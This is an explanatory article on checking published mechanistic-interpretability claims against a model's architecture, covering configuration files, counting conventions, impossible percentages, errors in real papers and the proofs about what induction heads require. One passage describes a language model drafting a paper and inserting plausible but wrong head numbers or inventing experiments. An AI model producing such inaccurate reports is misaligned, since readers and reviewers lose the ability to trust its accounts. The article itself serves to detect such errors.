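# Checking published interpretability claims against the architecture of the model studied

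## What an interpretability claim says about a model, and what the architecture settles in advance

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, part by part. It matters to AI safety because tests of behaviour can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. The typical finding is a mechanism claim: a statement that named components of a model produce a behaviour in a stated way. Testing such a claim usually takes an experiment, but not always. Here is one constructed for illustration:

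> In GPT-2 small, attention head 14 of layer 9 copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve attention heads in each layer, so a claim about what head 14 does in one of those layers can't be right, whether the heads are counted from zero or from one. No experiment could support the claim, because training changes the numbers inside the heads but doesn't add heads.

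An architecture check compares a claim about a model's mechanism with what the model's architecture allows. The architecture is the network's fixed design, meaning which components it has, how many, and how they connect, whatever values training gives the weights. A checkpoint is a released set of trained weights, and developers usually publish it with a configuration file that lists the layers, heads and widths.

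### The parts of a transformer

Most models in this literature are transformers. A transformer language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

At every token position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. If *x* stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, a standard layer updates it in two steps (leaving out a normalisation that rescales the numbers):

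- *x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*)
- *x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the sum at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together. Each head moves information between positions. To update position *i*, it computes a weight *a*(*i*,*j*) for each position *j* it may read from. These weights sum to one and determine how much the head reads from each position. The head then adds Σ *a*(*i*,*j*) · *x*ⱼ*W* to position *i*, where *W* is a learned matrix that determines what information it carries over.

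In GPT-style models, a causal mask sets each head's attention weights to zero for every position after the current one, so the head reads only from the current position and earlier ones (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In "Mary gave John a book", a head at "gave" can use "Mary" but not "John".

Unlike attention, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) processes each position separately. It takes the vector at that position, expands it, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers, which cannot move information between positions. It can only predict the next token from the present one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack".

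### Probing, ablation and activation patching

Researchers connect these parts with behaviour in three main ways.

Probing means training a small classifier to predict some property from vectors taken from inside the model. Suppose a probe on one layer accurately predicts whether the model will refuse a request. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) accepts this as evidence that one can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the refusal and the vectors the probe reads.

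Ablation removes a component, typically by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, to see what the model can no longer do. It can make an important head look minor, because other heads may compensate for the loss. For example, GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", and certain heads copy the name to the end of the prompt. When one of these heads is ablated, a backup head takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

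Activation patching is more targeted. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the same component's output with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The comparison doesn't test for anything the two prompts share, such as being in English or stating a location.

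The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying a component's values from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a working run tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give different results when more than one component is involved. If a behaviour needs two components together, corrupting either one removes the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the two components are interchangeable, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one leaves it intact.

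Patching gives much better evidence than probing, but according to Joshi and colleagues, it shows only that intervening at a given place in the model changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish that this place is *the* refusal mechanism.

To ablate or patch part of a model, a researcher has to pick a layer, often a head within it, and often a token position. These choices can be checked against the architecture. If a paper reports the effect of ablating head 14 in GPT-2 small, nobody can have made that measurement as described, because each layer of the model has only 12 heads.

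### What the design fixes and what training decides

We can write the model as a function *f*θ, where θ stands for all the weights. The architecture is the form of *f*, and a checkpoint is one value of θ. An experiment tests whether a claim holds for the checkpoint studied, while the architecture check determines whether any value of θ could make the claim true.

The architecture leaves much of how a model works to be determined by training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu et al., 2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, an open model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads, that differed only in random seed. For each run, it looked for the smallest set of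 heads that carries the answer to a task, meaning that patching those heads from another prompt makes the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. One run needed a single head and another needed five, although the two did the task about equally well, with 99% and 97% accuracy.

A mechanism's location also varies between training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token across seeds of a much smaller Pythia model. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, roughly a thousand steps in, but in different places in the network.

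Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured the same thing more broadly, retraining 26 configurations from scratch, most of them fifty times. They matched each head with its closest counterpart in the same layer of another run and scored how similar their attention patterns were. In an eight-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, so heads in the middle layers are the least likely to have a close match in another run.

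The architecture of GPT-2 small determines that it has 144 attention heads, but not which of them copies names. A finding about one checkpoint, such as "head 6 of layer 9 copies names", may not hold for another checkpoint with an identical configuration file.

### Three kinds of contradiction

Interpretability researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, with components (or the features they represent) as nodes and flows of information as edges. Under this definition, a claim conflicts with the architecture if it includes a node or edge that is not in the graph, or if it attributes to a real node a function that the node could not perform with any weights.

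**The component does not exist.** Head 14 is the simplest example. Another would be a claim that a fact is stored in the MLPs of one of the small attention-only transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied, since those models have no MLPs.

**The connection does not exist.** In a standard transformer, a claim usually fails this way because it has information flowing in the wrong direction. Every layer reads from and adds to the same residual stream, so any layer can in principle influence any later one, but no layer can influence an earlier one during the same prediction. A later layer's output can reach an earlier layer only after the model has emitted a token and taken it in again as input. A claim therefore fails if it says that a head in layer 8 sends its result to a head in layer 3 while both work on the same token. It also fails if it says that a head reads the output of another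 head in the same layer, or that a GPT-style model stores information about a word at a position before that word.

**The component cannot perform the computation.** A claim can describe components and connections that all exist and still conflict with the architecture, but showing the conflict takes an argument. For example, an induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Mary Smith" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "Mary" again, the head attends to "Smith" and raises the chance that "Smith" comes next. To do this, it must pick out "Smith" because "Mary" stood before it. A head in the first layer cannot do this, because its score for a position depends only on the token there, the current token, and their positions. The vector at "Smith" contains nothing about "Mary" until an earlier head copies that information there. Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues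 found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. A paper that reports one in the first layer of a standard transformer is wrong whatever the weights are, provided it means the same thing by "induction head". Claims of this kind usually need such a proviso because, unlike a missing head, which can be spotted from the configuration file, an impossible computation can be identified only from exactly what the paper says the component computes.

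Many current claims can barely be checked against the architecture. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers may not be the natural units of a network's computation, and much recent work instead describes mechanisms in terms of features, which are often directions in activation space. If a model has a fifth layer, every possible direction exists in that layer's residual stream. A claim that one of these directions represents refusal could easily be false, but the architecture will hardly ever rule it out.

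### Where a contradiction comes from

Suppose the sentence about head 14 turned up in a real paper. It could have got there in at least three ways.

It could be an honest slip. GPT-2 medium, the next model up, has sixteen heads per layer, so a researcher who ran the experiment on it and typed "small" would have produced the sentence from a good result. Experts do make mistakes of this size. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, explains in a single caption that "L15" means the 15th layer and "MLP12" the block in the 13th, which mixes counting from one with counting from zero. This does no harm there because the model has both layers, but in a label for the last layer, the same slip would refer to a layer that does not exist.

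The sentence could come from an unchecked AI-written paper, meaning one whose text was mostly written by a language model, whether or not its experiments are real. The experiment may have run without problems, but the model that drafted the text may have inserted a plausible attention head number where the results file had a different one or none.

A paper may also be fabricated, meaning that it reports experiments nobody ran or results nobody obtained. Fabrication is separate from who wrote the text, since people fabricated results long before language models existed and an AI-written paper can report sound work accurately. But a language model can also invent the experiment and write the paper about it.

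The contradiction looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the code, the logs or an answer from the authors. Without that evidence, a reader who finds that a reported head does not exist cannot conclude that the paper is fake.

### What the check can refute, and why it cannot confirm

The check refutes only the claim as written, about the checkpoint the paper names. If the claim requires head 14 and that checkpoint has no head 14, the claim is false. The paper's other claims may still be true, and so may a corrected version of this one if the experiment actually used GPT-2 medium.

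Passing the check means far less than failing it. If the constructed claim named head 11 instead of head 14, it would be possible but no better supported. For the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, looking for the smallest that carries the answer, and the architecture permits every one of those subsets.

Several explanations can fit the same trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. They found many different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what the units in a given circuit were doing. In *Position: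 Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue more generally that a description can be consistent with a model without identifying the cause of its behaviour. Consistency with the architecture alone is even weaker evidence, because it involves no measurement of the trained model, and anyone could make an invented result consistent by reading the configuration file first.

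## Contradictions that can be read from the model's published specification

For a model with public weights, the check takes four steps:

1. Identify the exact checkpoint, including its size and version.
2. Open its configuration file, and also the code that builds the network if the claim concerns how parts connect.
3. List every component and number that the paper reports about the model's internals, such as layers, heads, neurons, token positions and percentages.
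4. Compare each item with the file, first as written and then under the other usual ways of counting.

The exact checkpoint matters because models with similar names can have different designs. Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 heads, while the larger Pythia-1B has only 16 layers of 8 heads, so head 12 of layer 20 exists only in the smaller model. Sometimes a model's files identify the exact version. For example, a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models, has a configuration file with a 40-character identifier for the version of Meta's release it was made from.

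The code matters because a configuration file consists mostly of numbers, which don't show how a layer connects its parts. The file may also omit a number that the code then fills in. For example, the interpretability library TransformerLens calculates a missing head count by dividing the model's width by the width of one head, according to its settings page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig*.

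### A worked example: Llama 3 8B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on these open models, lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads for the 8B model. A copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists the same values as `num_hidden_layers`, `hidden_size`, `num_attention_heads` and `num_key_value_heads`. Both sources also list 14,336 neurons per MLP.

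An attention head computes a query *q*ᵢ from the vector at the current position *i* and a key *k*ⱼ from the vector at each position *j*. The attention weight *a*(*i*,*j*), which sets how much the head reads from position *j*, is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *d* is the width of the head (4,096/32 = 128 in Llama 3 8B). The information it reads comes from a third vector, the value *v*ⱼ. In the original transformer, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In Llama 3 8B, every head has its own queries, but groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, so the 32 heads use 8 sets, called key-value heads. This design, grouped-query attention, saves memory while the model generates text. By a formula in Raschka's explainer on model design, storing the keys and values of an 8,192-token text takes about 34 MB per layer with 8 key-value heads, compared with 134 MB with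 32.

The claims in this table are constructed for illustration:

| Claim about Llama 3 8B | What the specification contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 36 retrieves the capital of a country | 32 layers | Impossible |
| Head 40 of layer 12 copies names | 32 heads per layer | Impossible |
| Neuron 14,500 of layer 20 responds to dates | 14,336 neurons per MLP | Impossible |
| Editing the key weights of head 5 in layer 12 changed that head and no other in the layer | Four heads share each set of keys | Impossible as described |
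| Layer 32 predicts the final token | 32 layers | Possible if the paper counts from 1 |
| Head 31 of layer 31 copies names | 32 layers of 32 heads | Possible |

Only the claim about head 5 takes more than a comparison of two numbers to check. Venkatesh (2026) gives the rule in *Architecture, Not Scale*: counting from 0, query head *i* uses key-value head ⌊*i*/*r*⌋, where *r* is the number of query heads per key-value head and the brackets mean rounding down. With *r* = 4, query heads 4, 5, 6 and 7 all use key-value head 1, so editing its key weights changes the keys for all four.

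A researcher can still change one head's keys through software. TransformerLens has an option to "ungroup" the key-value heads, which gives each query head its own copy, so the researcher can alter only the copy that belongs to head 5. This is a real experiment, but the four heads no longer share keys in the altered network, and a paper should mention that. *Weight Patching* (2026), whose method intervenes on a head's weights, reports that its implementation slices out single heads fairly directly in Llama-2-13B, which has as many key-value heads as query heads, and uses a different slicing for Llama-3.1-8B, which has fewer key-value heads.

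### Innocent explanations for a number that is one too high

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31 or 1 to 32 depending on the paper's convention. A mention of "layer 32" therefore contradicts the specification only if the paper counts from 0. Other labels in the paper often show which convention it uses. *Beyond Patching* (2026) attributes subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M partly to a head it labels L11H11. The paper also names L11H0, so it counts heads from 0, and L11H11 is the last head of the model's twelfth and last layer. Similarly, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) names L15 H7 in Pythia-1B. It also refers to an L0 MLP, so it counts layers from 0, and L15 H7 is the highest label possible in that model. Both labels are consistent with the specifications, but a reader who assumed the wrong model size could wrongly reject them.

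Software can also lead a paper to count one layer too many. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared activations across 104 models and listed Llama 3 8B with 33 layers, but the model has 32. The extra layer probably comes from the library that most researchers use to run such models. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the hidden states a model returns include the output of the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, plus one output for each layer. For Llama 3 8B, that makes 33 sets of vectors, numbered from 0 for the embedding to 32 for the last layer.

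Depending on the counting convention, then, "layer 32" and even "layer 33" can refer to something real in this model, but "layer 36" can't. The software returns no extra head, so "head 32" makes sense if the count starts at 1, but "head 33" never does.

### Connections that the equations rule out

*AtP* (2024), a paper on tracing behaviour to components, explains that an attention head's queries, keys and values can affect later parts of the network only through that head's output. A diagram with an arrow straight from a head's keys to an MLP is therefore wrong for any standard transformer.

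**Parallel layers.** In the standard layer, as Ferrando and colleagues also write it, the MLP reads *x*′, the sum that already includes the attention output. GPT-J and the Pythia models run the two side by side instead. Leaving out normalisation, a parallel layer computes

*x*″ = *x* + attention(*x*) + MLP(*x*)

In the parallel design, the MLP receives *x*, which contains no output from the attention heads in its own layer. Suppose a paper reports that head 9 of layer 5 brings the subject's number to the end of the sentence and that the layer 5 MLP turns it into the right verb form. This could be true in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia-160M, where the claim would be possible only if the MLP were in a later layer, such as layer 6. Patching that head in Pythia-160M does not change the layer 5 MLP's output at all in the same forward pass, so a paper that reports even a small effect there has measured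 something else.

Pythia-160M's parallel design removes 144 connections that a standard model of the same size would have, one from each head to the MLP of its own layer. Pythia-160M has 11,467 connections, counting those from the embedding and every head and MLP to each head and MLP in later layers and to the final output. The embedding also connects to the heads and MLP of the first layer.

The head and layer counts in a configuration file don't show whether a model runs attention and the MLP in parallel or in sequence. TransformerLens has a separate setting for this, `parallel_attn_mlp`, and its documentation lists GPT-J as a model that uses the parallel design.

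**The causal mask.** In a GPT-style model, the mask hides later tokens, so two prompts that begin with the same tokens produce the same vectors in every layer up to the point where they diverge. For example, "Yesterday Mary gave John a book" and "Yesterday Mary gave John a ring" produce the same internal state at "John", so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing. A reported patching effect at "John" for this pair is therefore a mistake, perhaps caused by mislabelling the position. The rule doesn't hold for transformers such as BERT, which use context from both directions, so the reader has to confirm that the model is causal before using it.

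**Sliding windows.** Some models limit how far back a head can read. With a window of *w* tokens, including the current one, a head at position *i* reads only from positions *i* − *w* + 1 to *i*. If *w* = 4,096, a head at position 10,000 reads from position 5,905 onwards, so a claim that it attends to the first token of the text is false.

The first token can still influence position 10,000 indirectly, because each layer can pass information forward by up to 4,095 positions. After *L* layers the reach is *L*(*w* − 1), which is 8,190 positions after two layers and 12,285 after three. The first token is 9,999 positions away, so nothing at position 10,000 can depend on it before the third layer. A claim that places the influence in the second layer is therefore wrong, even if the paper does not mention direct attention.

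The attention window can also differ between versions of a model. The first release of Mistral 7B had a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, and version 0.2 removed it. Other models use windows in some layers and full attention in the rest, so the reader needs to know which type of attention the layer in question uses.

### Position encoding

GPT-2 small has a table of 1,024 learned position vectors and adds one of them to each token's vector before the first layer. A researcher can inspect, ablate or replace the vector for position 5. The table also limits the model's input to 1,024 tokens, because it has no vectors for later positions, such as 1,500.

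Llama 3 8B has no such table. It uses rotary encoding, which turns the queries and keys inside each attention head by an angle that depends on their position. For a pair of dimensions with rotation speed θ, the score between positions *i* and *j* is

(*R*(*i*θ)*q*) · (*R*(*j*θ)*k*) = *q* · *R*((*j* − *i*)θ)*k*

where *R* is a rotation by the given angle. Apart from the content of *q* and *k*, only the distance between the positions counts. The vector for "Mary" that enters the first layer is the same whether the word stands at position 3 or position 300. A paper that reports ablating "the position embedding for token 5" in Llama 3 8B names something that the model doesn't have.

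Some findings about position in such a model may still be correct. A probe might recover a token's position from a middle layer, because the heads can compute it. For example, a head that attends equally to all *i* positions up to the current one gives the first token a weight of 1/*i*. If the first token is a recognisable start marker, its contribution to the head's output shrinks as *i* grows, and later layers can compute the position from it. The configuration file for Llama 3 8B lists a maximum of 8,192 positions, but this is a weaker limit than GPT-2's, because the rotation formula can still be applied at position 9,000, although the model may perform badly there.

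### Experts, hybrids and models without a single residual stream

Many recent open models replace the MLP in some or all layers with a mixture of experts: a set of smaller MLPs, of which a router picks a few for each token. If *S*(*x*) is the set that the router picks for vector *x*, the layer adds

Σ *g*ₑ(*x*)·*E*ₑ(*x*), summed over the experts *e* in *S*(*x*)

where *E*ₑ is an expert and *g*ₑ its weight. Experts outside *S*(*x*) contribute nothing for that token. This gives the reader two more numbers to compare, the total number of experts and the number that each token uses.

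Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which Alibaba released in September 2025, has 512 experts per layer. The router picks 10 for each token, and one further expert processes every token. A claim about expert 600 must therefore be wrong, and so must a claim that 40 experts in one layer processed the same token. A claim that 40 experts across the whole model did so could be true, because each of the 48 layers selects its own experts. In some other models, the layers differ in structure. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* for one mixture-of-experts model includes a field for the type of MLP in each layer. "Expert 7 of layer 0" may not exist in such a model, because layer 0 may have an ordinary MLP.

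Qwen3-Next is also a hybrid model, with standard attention in one layer out of every four. Its configuration file lists 48 layers and 16 attention heads, but only 12 of those layers have standard attention, so the model has 192 standard attention heads. Multiplying 16 by all 48 layers would give 768, which is too many. The other 36 layers carry a fixed-size state from token to token, and their heads don't compute a separate softmax weight for each earlier position. A picture of the attention pattern in layer 10, which is one of these 36, would therefore need an explanation. It isn't necessarily an error, because researchers have derived attention-like patterns from Mamba and similar layers. A pure state-space model has no standard attention heads.

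A few designs alter the residual stream. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, uses attention residuals, in which each layer computes how much weight to give the outputs of earlier layers or blocks of layers, rather than reading their plain sum. Information still flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a claim that layer 30 feeds layer 20 contradicts this design too.

Attention residuals change the meaning of an experiment on "the residual stream at layer 20". In a standard transformer, replacing that vector at every position replaces everything that later layers receive from the first 20 layers. In a model with attention residuals, a later layer may still receive an earlier output directly, bypassing the replacement. A paper that claims to have cut off all earlier information at one point has to explain how it dealt with these other routes.

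### Claims about closed models

Developers of closed models usually publish neither the weights nor the configuration file. Given a claim that head 12 of layer 40 in GPT-4 suppresses refusals, nobody outside OpenAI can look up whether that head exists. It is more useful to ask how the researchers could have made the measurement. Customers who use a model through an API get back text and sometimes the probabilities of likely tokens, so they can't ablate a head or save a layer's output. Asking the model which heads were active doesn't help, because the answer is only more generated text.

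Some research on the internals of closed models is genuine. According to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring what models represent, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's activations into features, to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic and OpenAI did that work themselves. Access to a model's internals is plausible if an author works for the developer, if the paper describes a collaboration or evaluation agreement that included access, or if the developer has since released the weights. The developer's name alone isn't enough to rule out access, since OpenAI has published the weights of GPT-2 and its gpt-oss models.

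Customers can also learn a little about a closed model's internals from its outputs. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the public interface to recover the final projection matrix, and therefore the width, of two older OpenAI models. Their method doesn't recover individual heads or middle layers. If a paper by outside researchers reports those for a closed model without mentioning special access, the reader has good reason to doubt the experiment, though the mechanism may still exist. The researchers may have run an open model as a stand-in and described the result too broadly.

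### Percentages that no whole number of heads can produce

Suppose a paper reports that 7.3% of the heads in GPT-2 small take part in a task. The model has 144 heads. Ten heads would be 6.9% and eleven would be 7.6%, so no whole number of heads gives 7.3%.

The idea comes from the GRIM test, which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers devised in psychology to check whether a reported average is possible given the number of people who answered. If 20 people each give a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.48 can't be right. Similarly, a reported percentage *p* of a model's *n* components is possible only if 100*k*/*n* rounds to *p* for some whole number *k*.

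The test works best on small models. With 144 heads, there are 145 possible counts but 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0 to 100, so a percentage invented at random would fail about 86% of the time. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so its possible percentages are less than 0.1 points apart and every one-decimal figure passes. For a model that size, the test is useful only if the paper reports two decimals.

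A failure can have an ordinary cause. The 7.3% could be the average of two runs, one that found 10 of the 144 heads and another that found 11. It is also correct for 28 of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, so the paper may name the wrong model. Confusion with Pythia-160M would not explain the figure, because that model also has 144 heads.

An accuracy can look impossible when it is checked against the wrong total, as some of Venkatesh's results show. He tested factual recall with a set of 493 facts and reported accuracies of 0.345, 0.017 and 0.048 for three Qwen2.5 models after ablation in the first layer. No whole number of correct answers out of 493 rounds to 0.017 or 0.048, since 8 gives 0.016 and 9 gives 0.018, while 23 gives 0.047 and 24 gives 0.049. But one of the paper's conditions uses only the facts that each model could recall beforehand, which number 267, 299 and 330. Out of these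 totals, 92, 5 and 16 correct answers give the reported accuracies.

A table can also raise suspicion if few of its values are related by simple arithmetic. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared tables from human-written papers on language processing with tables whose numbers a language model had invented. In the human tables, neighbouring values in a row were more often related by simple arithmetic, as when one column gives the improvement over another. This is a tendency across many tables, so unlike an impossible percentage, it can't refute any particular number.

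### Errors in published papers

The errors below come from real papers and concern how each paper describes its models or experiments. None is a mechanism claim that the architecture rules out.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest contradictions, in its table of models. The study asked 77 models which of two objects is more similar to a third, compared the answers with human judgments, and looked for design choices that predict agreement. The table lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as having standard multi-head attention, but the model has 8 key-value heads for its 32 query heads. It also lists Qwen2.5-7B as having 32 heads and 8 key-value heads, while Venkatesh gives 28 and 4.

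Another row appears to combine two models. It is labelled GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, but it cites a paper from 2022 and gives a width of 6,144. Those details fit GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model from the research group EleutherAI, while gpt-oss-20b has a width of 2,880. These errors don't affect the similarity judgments, which came from running the models. They could affect the analysis of design choices if the regression used the same figures, because width is among the four properties that Studdiford and colleagues found most predictive.

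*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) makes a smaller mistake. It says of Llama 3.1 8B that "specific architectural details are not publicly disclosed", but Meta had published them in 2024. The paper's description of the model as an 8-billion-parameter transformer is consistent with the specification, and the mistake matters mainly to readers who believe it and therefore don't look for the details.

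A caption in Venkatesh's paper attributes the importance of the first layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B to key-value heads shared "across all query heads in that layer". The paper reports that the model has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads, so each key-value head serves only six query heads. This case is harder to judge because the caption may be loosely describing sharing in general.

The other passage attributes a 97.2% drop in accuracy to ablating one key-value head, but the table's caption attributes it to ablating every head in the layer. The layer has two key-value heads, so these are different experiments. They could give the same number if the remaining six query heads contributed nothing once the others were gone. However, the paper's explanation, a bottleneck at a single key-value head, depends on the drop having come from ablating only that head. Only the code or the logs can show which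 ablation produced the figure.

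## What theorems say a given architecture cannot compute

We need a proof to show that a component cannot compute what a paper reports, and most of the relevant proofs hold only under conditions on the model's size, the length of the text or the numerical precision. The induction head, which continues a repeated pattern, is a good example because researchers know how it works and what it requires.

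### Why an induction head needs two layers

Suppose a two-layer model reads "Mary Smith phoned John and Mary", with each word as one token, and should predict "Smith". In the algorithm that Elhage and colleagues found, a head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward:

| Position | Token | Information the first-layer head adds |
|---|---|---|
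| 1 | Mary | none |
| 2 | Smith | the previous token was "Mary" |
| 3 | phoned | the previous token was "Smith" |
| 4 | John | the previous token was "phoned" |
| 5 | and | the previous token was "John" |
| 6 | Mary | the previous token was "and" |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 6, it computes its query from "Mary" and its keys from the information in the last column. Only the key at position 2 matches, so the head attends to "Smith" and raises the score of "Smith" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions even though ordinary word statistics are no help in such sequences.

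Models that add position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, can use a second algorithm. A first-layer head at position 6 finds the earlier "Mary" and copies its position, 1. A second-layer head then attends to the next position, 2. A paper that reports an induction head in GPT-2 small but no head that attends to the previous token could therefore still be right. Both algorithms require two attention layers, though.

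### How large a one-layer model would have to be

A one-layer model might still do the same task without an induction head. Its heads could collect the whole text at the last position, and the MLP could then look up the answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that this takes a very large model when the text is long. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with *h* heads, vectors of width *m* and *p* bits of precision does this correctly for every text of length *n* over an alphabet of three symbols, then

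*hmp* = Ω(*n*)

which means that the product of the three is at least some constant times *n*. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant width are enough, and *p* has to grow only with log *n*.

The proof uses the model to send a message from Alice to Bob. Alice has *k* bits, *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, and Bob wants bit number *i*, but Alice doesn't know *i*. They form the sequence *e*₁ *f*₁ *e*₂ *f*₂ … *e*ₖ *f*ₖ ?, in which Bob sets *e*ᵢ to "?" and every other *e* to 0. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The correct final output is the symbol that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

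In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, and each term in it depends only on one token, that token's position and the final "?". Alice can add up the terms for her tokens and send Bob the totals, using a number of bits proportional to *hmp*. Bob then adds his terms and completes the computation. Alice must send at least *k* bits for Bob to be able to recover any bit he might choose, so *hmp* must grow in proportion to *k*, and therefore to the length of the text.

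The theorem excludes less than its title suggests. For a one-layer model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small (12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers), the product *hmp* is 147,456. With the rounding used in the proof, a contradiction arises only for texts of almost 900,000 tokens. Counting only the 64 numbers that each head carries would lower this to about 74,000 tokens, but GPT-2 small reads at most 1,024. The theorem therefore doesn't refute a claim that such a model completes repeated patterns. A claim that one of its heads is an induction head is still false, because of the simpler argument about what a first-layer head can read.

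Results from training are consistent with this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this gain rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction loss), and induction heads formed at the same time. In one-layer models, the heads never formed and the gain stayed small.

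### A design change that reverses the result

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture slightly. They let each head mix the key at position *j* with the key before it:

*k*ⱼ′ = σ(α)*k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α))*k*ⱼ₋₁

The head learns the number α, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. In the example above, the key at "Smith" now contains part of the key for "Mary", so a first-layer head can find "Smith" by searching for "Mary". One-layer models with this change learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned it sooner than they did without the change.

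The change also breaks the proof of the lower bound. The keys for Alice's tokens now depend on the neighbouring tokens, which belong to Bob, so she can no longer compute her totals alone.

In a model with twelve heads, letting each key depend on more than one token adds only twelve parameters. A reader could easily miss this change because the layer and head counts stay the same. Before rejecting a claim that the first layer contains an induction head, the reader has to confirm in the code that each key depends on only one token. The rule that a first layer can't contain an induction head doesn't carry over to architectures such as Mamba, which mixes neighbouring tokens inside each layer.

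### Eight links in five layers

Despite the two-layer requirement, comparing the number of steps in a reported mechanism with the number of layers is not a valid check, because a transformer processes all positions at once. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task in which the model repeats the induction step *k* times. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last earlier "a" has a "b" after it, so the answer for one step is "b". The last "b" before that one has a "c" after it, so the answer for two steps is "c".

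Following eight such links seems to need nine layers, one to copy the previous token and one for each link. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough, which is five for *k* = 8:

1. The first layer copies the previous token to each position.
2. The second layer finds, for every position, where one link leads.
3. In the third layer, each position reads the result stored at the place its own link leads to, and so learns where two links lead.
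4. The fourth layer does the same with the two-link results, which gives four links.
5. The fifth layer gives eight.

They also trained small transformers on texts of 100 tokens with up to 16 links. Four-layer models did well on up to four links, five-layer models on up to eight, and six-layer models on up to 16. The attention patterns closely resembled the proof's intermediate results. Counting steps is therefore not enough to reject a claim that a five-layer model follows eight links.

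An induction head can match the last several tokens instead of just one, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to do this for any fixed number of tokens.

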